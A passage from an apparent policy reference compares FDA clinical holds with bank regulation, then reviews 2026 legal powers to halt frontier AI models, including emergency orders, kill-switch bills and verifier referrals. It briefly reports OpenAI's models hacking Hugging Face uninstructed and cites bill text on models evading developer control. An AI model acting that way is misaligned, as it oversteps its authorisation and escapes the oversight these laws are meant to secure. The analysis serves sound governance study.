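None of these grounds sets a numerical limit. A risk that is reasonable for someone dying of cancer may be unreasonable for a healthy volunteer, so a single limit on side effects would be too strict for some trials and too lax for others. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives examples of plans that could lead to a hold. In one, a reviewer can see the danger before anyone falls ill, because the sponsor intends to dose every volunteer at the same time with a drug that could well cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction.

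The FDA can stop a trial without showing that the drug is dangerous if the sponsor has not supplied enough evidence to judge the risk. This puts much of the burden of proof on the sponsor. By contrast, the OCC and FDIC must now show actual or likely harm before they can call a bank's practice unsafe.

### How a hold begins and ends

When reviewers find possible grounds for a hold, they must first try to resolve the issue with the sponsor, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), a staff manual, leaves the decision to the director of the review division, who may not delegate it. The director can impose a hold by telephone but must send a written explanation within 30 days.

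A full hold stops every trial under the application, while a partial hold stops only some of them, or part of one, such as the highest dose. When a hold stops a trial already under way, no new patients may join. Patients already taking the drug should stop, unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

To restart the trial, the sponsor must answer every deficiency listed in the FDA's letter. The agency then has 30 days to lift the hold or explain why it remains, a deadline Congress wrote into law in 1997. The 30 days begin only when the response is complete, meaning that it addresses every point, even if it doesn't resolve them all. Staff have 14 days to tell a sponsor that something is missing.

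If the FDA does not respond to an application in time, the trial may start, but a missed deadline does not lift a hold already in place. Suppose an application arrives on 1 March. The trial may start on 31 March unless the FDA objects. On 28 March, the director telephones to impose a hold, and must send the explanation by 27 April. The sponsor submits a complete response on 1 June, so the FDA must answer by 1 July. If the FDA misses that date, the trial stays on hold.

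A sponsor that disagrees with a hold can ask the FDA to reconsider. If all trials under an application stay on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the application inactive. It can also terminate an application. It normally gives the sponsor a chance to respond first, but can act at once if continuing the trials would put people in immediate and substantial danger.

The regulations set no deadline for the FDA to impose a hold once a trial is running. Sponsors must report within seven days any unexpected deaths and life-threatening reactions that the drug may have caused, and within 15 days other serious unexpected reactions. FDA staff decide how to respond to those reports. Sponsors sometimes stop a trial before the FDA acts. Wu (2026) reports in *Novartis, Bristol Myers pause autoimmune CAR-T trials due to safety concerns* that in August 2026 side effects led Novartis to halt development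 of a cell therapy for several diseases, and that Bristol Myers Squibb voluntarily paused its own programme.

### How often, why and for how long

In fiscal year 2013, the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 first-time applications and placed 125 of them (8.9%) on hold within the first 30 days. FDA staff later reviewed the hold letters to find out why.

| Reason for the hold | Applications |
|---|---|
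| Quality of the product alone | 35 |
| Clinical plan alone | 34 |
| Animal toxicology alone | 17 |
| A combination of these | 39 |

Very few of these holds responded to harm that had already occurred in people. Of the 67 applications with clinical problems, 62 had gaps in the plan, such as poor safeguards for choosing patients or no criteria for stopping treatment. Only five had failed to address a known safety concern. Most product quality problems also involved missing or inadequate information, such as an absent certificate of analysis.

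Just over half of the 125 applications came off hold within a year, after a median of 111 days. Including those never held, more than 95% of the year's applications were active within 12 months. These figures exclude holds on trials already under way, where the FDA is more likely to be reacting to injuries or deaths.

The rate for cancer drugs was similar. Manning and colleagues at the FDA found that the agency had held 75 (7.8%) of 956 products with applications from 2014 to 2017. Two-thirds of these holds came before a phase 1 trial began, according to Awesome Capital's *Is the FDA Pressing Pause on More Cancer Trials?* (2024), a repost of a Medscape article. Holds were most likely for first-in-human trials and inexperienced sponsors. Less standardised products fare worse. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* found that about a quarter of applications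 for plant-based drugs initially ended in a hold or withdrawal.

The total number of holds has risen, although published counts disagree. The Wall Street Journal obtained FDA figures showing 747 holds in 2022, compared with an average of 557 a year from 2011 to 2016. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023), also based on FDA data, counts 380 at the drug centre in fiscal 2022 and 115 at the biologics centre, which handles gene therapies and vaccines, in the calendar year. The two may have counted partial or repeated holds differently. Part of the increase comes from growth in research. The Journal found that holds rose by 66% and applications by 43% between 2014 and 2021, which works out at about 16% more holds per application.

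### Stopping rules and monitoring boards

The FDA's own standards contain no numbers, but many trial protocols include numerical triggers, called stopping rules. For example, *Rapid intravenous symptom-inhibiting fentanyl induction (SIFI)*, the protocol for a small pilot study of people who use unregulated fentanyl, requires the investigators to stop enrolling people if two participants have serious adverse events possibly related to the study in their first week. They must also stop if drug-related events need intervention in 5 or more of the first 10 participants, 10 of the first 20, 15 of the first 30 or 20 of the first 40. Before resuming, they must revise the protocol and get approval from an ethics board.

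The error rates of such a rule are easy to calculate if participants react independently. The table covers only the rule for the first ten participants.

| True share of participants who would need intervention | Chance that 5 or more of the first 10 do |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3% |
| 40% | 37% |
| 60% | 83% |

If the investigators consider an event rate of 20% acceptable and 60% far too high, the rule gives a false alarm in 3% of trials where the true rate is 20% and misses the danger in 17% of trials where it is 60%. The later checks would catch some of the misses. But someone must still judge whether the drug caused each event, and in this study the investigators themselves track the events.

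Larger trials often assign safety monitoring to a data monitoring board, a group of independent doctors and statisticians. Patients and investigators in these trials usually don't know who is receiving the drug and who a placebo. The board can see the results for each group, so it may notice that more patients are dying in one group while everyone else sees only the total number of deaths.

A board that checks the data repeatedly is more likely to mistake chance for a real effect. If a drug has no effect and the board applies the usual 5% test of statistical significance at five evenly spaced looks, it will find a "significant" difference in about 14% of trials. Statisticians therefore require stronger evidence at early looks. Under one common method, O'Brien–Fleming boundaries, the first of five looks requires a result that chance would produce less than once in 100,000 trials, and the last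 uses a threshold close to the usual 5%. Boards generally accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, because missing a danger is worse than stopping a trial too soon.

A board can also raise a false alarm. *Design and conduct of the activated protein C and corticosteroids* describes a French trial of treatments for septic shock, a life-threatening response to infection. In July 2014 the board asked for a careful examination of serious adverse events, and the sponsor suspended the trial the same month. Recruitment resumed a few months later, and the steroid treatment turned out to reduce deaths.

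Monitoring boards normally advise the sponsor, which can reject their advice. The FDA requires a board only for certain emergency research in which patients cannot consent, and otherwise recommends one for high-stakes trials. A protocol's stopping rule thus binds the sponsor, as an if-then commitment binds an AI company, but does not oblige the FDA to act.

### Fialuridine: deaths that looked like the disease

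Fialuridine was an experimental drug for hepatitis B, a viral infection that can destroy the liver. In June 1993, researchers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) were giving it to 15 outpatients when one was suddenly hospitalized with liver failure. They ended the trial at once, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995), but the drug's effects continued after the last dose. Seven of the 15 patients developed severe liver damage. Five died, and two survived after liver transplants.

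The drug slowly damaged mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce its energy, and the harm took weeks or months to show. Some patients in earlier, shorter trials had fallen ill or died after treatment ended, and doctors had attributed this to hepatitis or other illnesses. Even a sudden worsening of liver test results could mean that the immune system was destroying infected cells, a possible sign of successful treatment.

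Three inquiries disagreed about how foreseeable the deaths were. An FDA task force reviewed the earlier trials together and saw warning signs that researchers had explained away one at a time. The agency then accused investigators and companies of breaking reporting and protocol requirements. An NIH panel found "a new and unique form of delayed drug toxicity" and called the deaths an apparently unavoidable accident, according to BioCentury's *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU* (1994). The Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, also concluded that the researchers could not have prevented the deaths, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deaths in Drug Test Called Unavoidable* (1995).

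Both sides had a case. Suppose a disease kills 2% of patients in a year and a drug doubles that to 4%. In a trial with 100 patients, the drug would cause an average of two extra deaths. But even if the drug were harmless, four or more patients would die in about one trial in seven. A single small trial therefore can't reliably show whether the drug is causing deaths, especially without a placebo group, which the NIH trial lacked. Pooling several trials gives a better chance of spotting the pattern, but somebody must be responsible for checking the pooled data.

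The FDA proposed requiring sponsors to submit cumulative reports of deaths and serious reactions every six months. The Pharma Letter reports that the Institute of Medicine opposed the plan as a "substantial impediment" to drugs for life-threatening diseases. The objection was reasonable, since patients with these diseases often become sicker whatever they take, and more reports would mean more false alarms. In 2010 the FDA adopted a narrower rule, which requires sponsors to report expected kinds of illness when a pooled analysis shows that they occur more often among patients receiving the drug than in a control group.

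### Jesse Gelsinger: a trigger that nobody pulled

Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, had a mild form of a genetic disorder that prevents the liver from clearing ammonia. Diet and medicine kept it under control. In September 1999 he volunteered for a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, which used a modified cold virus to carry a working gene into the liver. Four days after the infusion, he died of a massive immune reaction.

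Unlike the fialuridine study, this trial had already produced the relevant warnings. According to the FDA, earlier patients had suffered liver reactions severe enough that the protocol required halting the trial, but the investigators continued and did not promptly tell the agency. The consent form also left out the deaths of monkeys given high doses of a related treatment. The FDA also found that Gelsinger's ammonia level was above the trial's limit shortly before the infusion.

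In January 2000, the FDA put all gene therapy trials at the university's institute on hold. Five years later, the university and a participating hospital in Washington paid a total of just over $1 million to settle the government's claims that researchers had misrepresented the trial's findings. Neither admitted wrongdoing.

The FDA could have imposed a hold before Gelsinger's death if it had received the reports in time. The investigators, who controlled the readings, had reasons to carry on. They had spent years on the project, and the institute's director held a stake in a company that stood to benefit from the research. Failures to report were also widespread. The NIH separately required gene therapy researchers to report serious adverse events. When it asked them to send in any reports they had missed, it found that it had promptly received only 39 of the 691 from trials with similar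 viruses.

In response, the FDA and NIH tightened monitoring of gene therapy trials. The FDA's draft guidance *The Use of Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct* (2002) proposed holds against investigators who seriously broke the rules or submitted false information, when necessary to protect volunteers. A failure to report would then be a reason to intervene even before anyone had established whether the drug was harmful.

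### Holds that ended too soon

A prompt hold can still fail if the FDA lifts it based on a wrong explanation of the harm. In 2016 the biotechnology company Juno was testing JCAR015, a cancer treatment made from patients' own immune cells. Three of the first 20 patients died. Snyder, De Alwis and colleagues (2022) report in *Clinical Holds in Early Oncology Drug Development* that investigators blamed fludarabine, a drug that prepared patients for the treatment. The FDA imposed a hold on 7 July and lifted it on 12 July, and the trial resumed without fludarabine. Two more patients died, the trial stopped again in November, and Juno later abandoned the therapy.

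The explanation was plausible, and the disease was deadly enough that delay could also harm patients. But the trial restarted before anyone had tested the explanation, so its patients bore the risk that it was wrong. Juno switched to a redesigned version of the therapy, which the FDA eventually approved.

Magrolimab, a drug for blood cancers, is a more ambiguous case. The FDA placed a partial hold on its trials in January 2022 and lifted it that April, according to Pink Sheet. In February 2024 Gilead, the sponsor, ended a large trial because the drug did not work and patients receiving it had a higher risk of death. The FDA then placed all trials of the drug in two blood cancers on hold. A longer first hold might have spared some patients, but it would also have stopped the trial that produced the clear evidence of harm.

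### Elevidys: when the product is already on sale

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. The FDA approved it in 2023 for some young patients and broadened the approval in 2024, when the head of its biologics centre overruled sceptical staff. In March 2025 the manufacturer, Sarepta, disclosed that a teenager had died of liver failure after treatment. A second teenager's death followed in June. Sarepta stopped supplying the drug to patients who could no longer walk, as was the case for both teenagers.

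A third death became public in July, that of a man in a trial of a different Sarepta therapy that used the same virus to deliver its gene. On 18 July the FDA placed the company's related trials on hold and asked it to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused to stop supplying boys who could still walk because it saw no new danger to them, but it agreed to stop three days later.

The FDA investigated the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil, announced on 28 July that Elevidys had not caused it, and recommended that shipments resume for patients who could walk. Vinay Prasad, who ran the agency's biologics centre, left the next day after attacks from conservative activists and patient advocates, and returned less than two weeks later. In November the FDA restricted the approval to patients who can walk and added its strongest type of warning, about liver failure.

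It is hard to tell how much the FDA's decision to relax the pause was based on evidence and how much on pressure. The finding about the Brazilian boy was a medical reason to relax it, and the known deaths from Elevidys had been among patients who could not walk. Families also had a strong argument for access, because boys with Duchenne lose muscle that they cannot regain. But the FDA decided during a political campaign against the official responsible, and no predefined rule determined what evidence would start or end the pause.

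The FDA also had less legal power over sales than over trials. A clinical hold applies to research, so it could stop Sarepta's trials but not sales of an approved drug. The agency can suspend the licence of a product that endangers health, but it first made a request that Sarepta was free to refuse. Eight months passed between the first disclosed death and the narrower approval. By July 2026, sales were declining and competitors were emerging, according to *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026).

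### The complaint that holds cost lives

Patients also suffer when the FDA delays a drug that works. The 33 publicly disclosed holds on cell and gene therapies between 2020 and 2022 lasted an average of 6.2 months, and some lasted more than 19. Small companies may run short of money during a hold. Snyder and colleagues found that a hold over toxicity in a cancer trial cut the market value of small and medium-sized companies by a median of 15%, compared with 0% for large ones. Their sample was small, and it may understate the damage because it excluded companies that had disappeared.

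Some holds look like false alarms. In October 2023 the FDA stopped new enrolment in trials of lacutamab, a lymphoma drug, after a patient died. It lifted the hold in January 2024, after the agency and the company concluded that the drug had not caused the death. Patients who were benefiting from the drug could continue treatment during the hold, which limited the harm from the delay.

A longer hold delayed a spinal injection for spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. In 2019 the FDA put a partial hold on its development because of nerve damage in monkeys, when only four of the 24 patients planned for the highest dose had joined the trial. According to *Intrathecal Onasemnogene Abeparvovec for Sitting, Nonambulatory Patients with Spinal Muscular Atrophy*, investigators found no sign of similar damage in treated patients, and the FDA lifted the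 hold in July 2021. It approved the treatment for patients aged two and over in November 2025. With hindsight the 21-month delay seems too long, but a trial with only 32 patients could have missed a rare injury, and the FDA did not have the later animal results when it imposed the hold.

Critics also argue that the 30-day default encourages unnecessary holds. Marc Scheineson, a former FDA official who now represents companies, told Pink Sheet that the agency's questions tend to arrive on the 29th day and that some trials never come off hold, even after several rounds of questions. Sceptics suspect that reviewers ask these questions to buy time. A short deadline could plausibly have this effect, because a reviewer who has not finished must either let the trial start or stop it. The 2013 figures suggest that the problem is limited, since the FDA let more than nine in ten applications proceed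 on time, but they do not show how many of the 125 holds a telephone call could have avoided.

Two members of Congress raised that concern about gene therapies in March 2023. Peter Marks, then head of the biologics centre, pointed to growth in trials, inexperienced sponsors and incomplete applications, and had also acknowledged his staff's workload. Holds on cell and gene therapies had halved by then, from 147 in 2018 to 70 in 2022.

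A sponsor that believes a hold is arbitrary can sue, but this is rare. The gene therapy company Regenxbio sued in November 2019, claiming that the FDA had stopped its eye-disease programme without warning or a reasoned explanation. The FDA lifted the hold two months later, in January 2020, which is a long wait for a small company. Regenxbio has since faced holds on its treatment for the genetic disorder Hunter syndrome. The second hold of 2026 came after investigators found masses on the spines of five patients, according to *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy* (Alvarado, 2026).

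Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a hold was justified, because the FDA treats applications as commercially confidential and does not publish its hold letters. Listed companies generally tell their shareholders about a hold, but they choose how to describe the reasons. Researchers quoted by CGTLive (2024) call this lack of information a major limitation of their study of holds. In 2017 Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy head of the FDA, and colleagues proposed that the agency disclose every hold and publish a summary of its reasons within ten days of imposing or lifting one.

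A public summary of a hold could leave out manufacturing secrets and early results, which companies have a legitimate interest in keeping from competitors. Secrecy can also make trials less safe, because researchers testing a similar drug may not learn why another trial stopped. It also prevents anyone outside the FDA from counting the agency's false alarms. Banking law is better in this respect, because the inspector general's report on a costly bank failure is public.

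### Clinical holds compared with prompt corrective action

The two regimes differ on nearly every part of a trigger.

| Part | PCA for banks | Clinical hold |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Capital ratios | Any evidence about risk, or a lack of evidence |
| Threshold | Fixed percentages | Judgements such as "unreasonable and significant risk" |
| Verifier | The bank reports and examiners check | The sponsor reports and FDA reviewers assess |
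| Duty or permission | Regulators must act below certain levels | The FDA may act |
| Deadline | 90 days to close a critically undercapitalised bank, with exceptions | 30 days to review a new application; none for stopping a running trial |
| Default outcome | Some limits apply automatically, but closure needs an order | A new trial may start; a running one continues; a held one stays stopped |
| Exit condition | Capital back above the threshold | The FDA is satisfied that the deficiencies are fixed |

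PCA's strength is that it requires regulators to act, and its main weakness is that its indicator responds late. The FDA can impose a clinical hold earlier, on the basis of a suspicious animal study or a missing safeguard, as it did with most of the applications it held in 2013. However, it has no duty to act even after a death, and a sponsor has no numerical target to meet to get a hold lifted. Both regimes are vulnerable because they depend on reports from the company they restrict, as IndyMac's backdated capital and the unreported reactions in the Gelsinger trial showed, although an official helped falsify IndyMac's figures.

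The FDA can impose hundreds of holds a year on incomplete evidence partly because a hold is mild. It is often partial and usually temporary, whereas putting a bank into receivership is close to irreversible. A held drug also has few users, and no one else depends on it yet. Once Elevidys was on the market, the FDA faced a company with revenue to protect and families who wanted the treatment, and it had to start by asking the company to stop shipments voluntarily.

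## What can governments now do to stop a frontier model?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department directed the American AI developer Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models then went offline worldwide, and the government reversed the directive within three weeks. No published rule specified what would trigger such an order or end it. Anthropic could not have checked beforehand whether its models exceeded a limit, and other developers could not tell whether they would receive a similar order.

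In the banking cases, officials with clear legal powers often waited for years. Here the government intervened even though its legal authority was in doubt. Legislators who design a trigger for AI therefore have to guard against arbitrary action as well as delay.

The directive concerned foreign access, but everyone lost the models. A developer that cannot reliably tell foreign customers from domestic ones can comply only by cutting off both. Even if a limit on foreign access worked exactly as written, it would not protect against a dangerous model's domestic users or against what the model might do inside the company.

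The quick reversal could mean that Anthropic fixed a real danger, that officials corrected a mistake, or that they dropped a justified order under pressure, so it does not show that the directive was a false alarm. Outsiders had the same difficulty interpreting the FDA's pause of Elevidys, because that case also had no threshold to compare the evidence with.

### Voluntary reviews and a December deadline

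On 2 June, ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order that set up federal agency reviews of new frontier models. The reviews were voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). An executive order can tell agencies how to use the powers they have, but only Congress can give them new powers over companies.

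In practice, the government has since gained a good deal of influence over who gets new models and when. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring official approval before each release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

A voluntary accord followed in September, with deadlines in December. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the White House announced a Super Intelligence Force in October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

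If developers keep to the deadline, this arrangement will have auditors at work before Congress has passed any of the bills discussed below. But the deadline is voluntary, so a developer that misses it on 1 January will have broken a promise but will face no automatic legal consequence. The government is also not obliged to act on the auditors' findings.

Informal influence also leaves little to review. A developer that delays a release because officials would prefer it to wait has no order to challenge, whereas a bank director dismissed by a regulator under section 38 can at least petition for reinstatement. The developer also has a reason not to complain, because it will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. Bank supervisors preferred informal persuasion, which appealed to both them and the banks for similar reasons.

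### The laws in force

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Under California's SB 53, for example, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not require the state to restrict a model after receiving a report, or create an emergency order for doing so.

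Such laws could still supply the information that a later trigger would need. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

Some Californian legislators want to go further, and on 7 December they introduced a package that would place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The moratorium would apply to a whole class of development from the start rather than after a measured event, so it is not a trigger. This would remove officials' temptation to delay, but it would stop harmless projects as well as dangerous ones.

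European Union law already lets officials take a model off the market. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026.

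The Act makes each step towards such a request discretionary. A panel of independent scientists may alert the Commission's AI Office to a model that poses a concrete risk at EU level. The AI Office may then evaluate the model. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission may ask for measures to reduce it, and may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. Article 93 sets no deadline for any of these steps, so a cautious official could spend months on each without breaking the law.

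The Commission must justify any demand for measures against a systemic risk with an evaluation. Its strongest measures concern the supply of a model on the European market, so they would not directly stop a developer from training a model in another country or using it internally. Some of the dangers discussed at the start of this reference arise during training and internal use.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

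The most detailed American proposal is section 8 of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (text of 22 July 2026). Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, put his name to the bill after working on an earlier draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

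The definition of catastrophic risk requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon in ways that public sources do not; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

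These numbers cover the severity of the incident but not its probability. Suppose two evaluators agree that an incident would kill thousands, but one puts the chance of a model causing it within a year at 1% and the other at one in 10,000. The bill does not specify whether either probability makes the risk "material", so the Secretary has to decide. No measurement could place a model above or below this threshold the way a leverage ratio of 3.6% makes a bank undercapitalised, whatever its regulator thinks.

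The word "imminent" narrows the test less than it seems to, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires the risk to be present or impending, but the catastrophe itself may be years away. A model that could help a terrorist at some unknown date presents a risk today. A court might well read the phrase more strictly, since it appears in a section on emergencies. The power would then often become available too late to stop training, because an unfinished model rarely poses an immediate threat.

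The bill omits one ground for a clinical hold, a lack of information about the danger. Under section 8, the Secretary must find, or preliminarily determine, that the risk exists. A developer that withholds information may face penalties under other parts of the bill, but missing information is not in itself a reason to stop its model.

#### What happens after an order

The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination and takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip both by explaining in writing why the danger is too urgent to wait. A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis and principal reasons.

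The deadlines are easiest to follow in an example. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The provisional order takes effect |
| 11 March | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing, which it does |
| 10 April | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| 14 April | The Secretary issues a final order, and the developer can now challenge it in court |
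| 15 April | The provisional order would have lapsed on this day |
| 13 July | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define that phrase, and the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, runs the hearing. In court, the burden shifts to the developer, and the judge can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. This is the usual test for federal agency decisions, and it is fairly generous to the agency. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it.

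Courts could not review a provisional order until there was a final order, except on constitutional claims. In the example, the developer waits 44 days for court review. An intervention as short as the one in June would be over before then. Section 8 would not require the department to publish a provisional order, but the department would have to send Congress a copy within three days. It would have to publish final orders, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets and national security. Even so, the department would disclose more than the FDA does about clinical holds.

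The bill protects developers mainly by making orders expire. In the example, the provisional order ends only five days after the deadline for a decision on the hearing. If the Secretary has not decided when the 45 days run out, the provisional order lapses and no final order can follow. The Secretary cannot issue another provisional order for the same activity unless the facts have changed materially. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts, though the bill does not limit the number of renewals.

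A default that lifts the restriction is the opposite of the dam rule in the first section, where the water must be lowered if the inspector does nothing. It also differs from a clinical hold, which stays in place if the FDA misses its deadline. Expiry protects well against an official who wants to keep a company under restriction without justifying it. But it also means that a dangerous model comes back if the department is short of staff, loses track of the dates or cannot finish its technical work in six weeks.

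Section 8 does not require the Secretary to impose an order, but the Secretary must lift one if the developer meets the criteria for ending it. Each order must state those criteria and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. A developer can apply to have an order lifted at any time and should get an answer within 14 days.

#### The 72-hour referral

The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a licensed private body that checks their safety work. The requirement covers companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. If an IVO determines that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours.

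The Secretary then receives the referral "for consideration". The bill sets no deadline for considering it and does not require the Secretary to record a decision to do nothing, so an official could ignore a verifier's report of catastrophic danger without violating section 8 of the FRONTIER Act. By contrast, the EU's 2014 regime for weak banks requires supervisors to decide explicitly whether to intervene and to document their choice.

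The test for a referral is also narrower than the test for an order. An IVO compares the size and likelihood of a model's catastrophic risk with those of its expected benefits. If it thinks the benefits outweigh the risk, it has no duty to refer the model, however imminent the risk. The Secretary's power to issue an order does not depend on benefits. An IVO might therefore have no duty to refer a model with great medical promise and a serious potential for misuse, even though the Secretary could stop it. Developers below the size threshold do not need an IVO. The Secretary could still stop their models, but would have to learn of the danger in some other way, such as from an incident report.

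If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the Secretary must apply them and write a technical assessment before making a finding. Section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, and a Secretary might prefer not to because of this obligation, much as bank regulators avoided the commitments of section 39. The July text also allows a Commerce official to raise the thresholds for computing power and company size by regulation, but not to lower them.

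#### Closing the other routes

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ignore any other restriction that rested wholly or substantially on that ground, and sue to have it declared unlawful. If this rule had applied in June, the Commerce Department could still have acted without notice if it was relying on such a risk. But it would have had to tell Anthropic what the danger was, say what would end the order and inform Congress.

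The protection depends on the reason the government gives. Officials who restricted a model to keep it from a foreign rival, for example, could argue that the clause did not apply. Courts would then have to decide what the government's real reason was, probably without seeing all the evidence.

Violating an order would carry civil penalties of up to $10 million a day and, for wilful violations, up to ten years in prison. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless the order provided otherwise, later models trained substantially on its outputs. Without that rule, a developer could comply by switching the model off and then continue with a close copy.

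The table compares section 8 with the EU's power, using the seven parts of a trigger.

| Part | FRONTIER Act, section 8 (July text) | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Risk from a model's development, deployment or internal use | A provider's breach of its duties, or a systemic risk |
| Threshold | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | "Serious and substantiated concern" for measures against systemic risk |
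| Verifier | The Secretary of Commerce, sometimes after an IVO's referral | The AI Office, or experts it appoints |
| Duty or permission | May act | May act |
| Deadline | None for acting; orders lapse after 45 or 90 days | None |
| Default outcome | The model keeps running, or returns when an order lapses | The model stays on the market |
| Exit condition | The criteria in the order, or the end of the risk | No fixed test; binding commitments by the provider can close a case |

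Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues report that the December version still lets the government block dangerous models and still relies on IVOs, but sets no binding federal safety standards. The biggest change is that the new version leaves stronger state laws in place. The July text barred states from imposing their own duties on developers in the areas the bill covered, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of that clause.

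### The rival proposals

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, and companies would need the technical means to comply, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and co-sponsors from both parties introduced the bill in July, soon after OpenAI's models hacked the AI startup Hugging Face without being instructed to. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also wants a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

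The bill's test is whether a system is capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Capability is easier to test than risk, because an evaluator can measure what a model can do without predicting who will use it and how. But the same model may be fairly safe in a locked laboratory and very dangerous on a public website. A capability test alone would treat both cases the same, which makes false alarms more likely as models become more powerful. It would also give developers less credit for good safeguards.

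The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating development itself. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. They published an outline in November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or offered them to customers. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

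The draft would also allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A numerical limit on growth could work as a real threshold, since a company would know when it was getting close. But the draft does not oblige CAISI to demand such limits.

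Maloy argues that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use, which places more of the burden on developers than section 8 of the FRONTIER Act does. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a "targeted" emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That power would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months, so they would begin in July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model, but most of the testing system meant to show when to do so would not be in place.

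Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and IVOs would do the checking. This reverses the default, because a model would stay unreleased if the regulator did nothing, and an official who hesitated would no longer expose the public to it. Delay would instead put the developer and its customers at risk, and officials would have the same reasons as an FDA reviewer to be too cautious. A 30-day default like the one for new drug trials would limit the delay, but it could also rush officials into a wrong decision.

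Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today.

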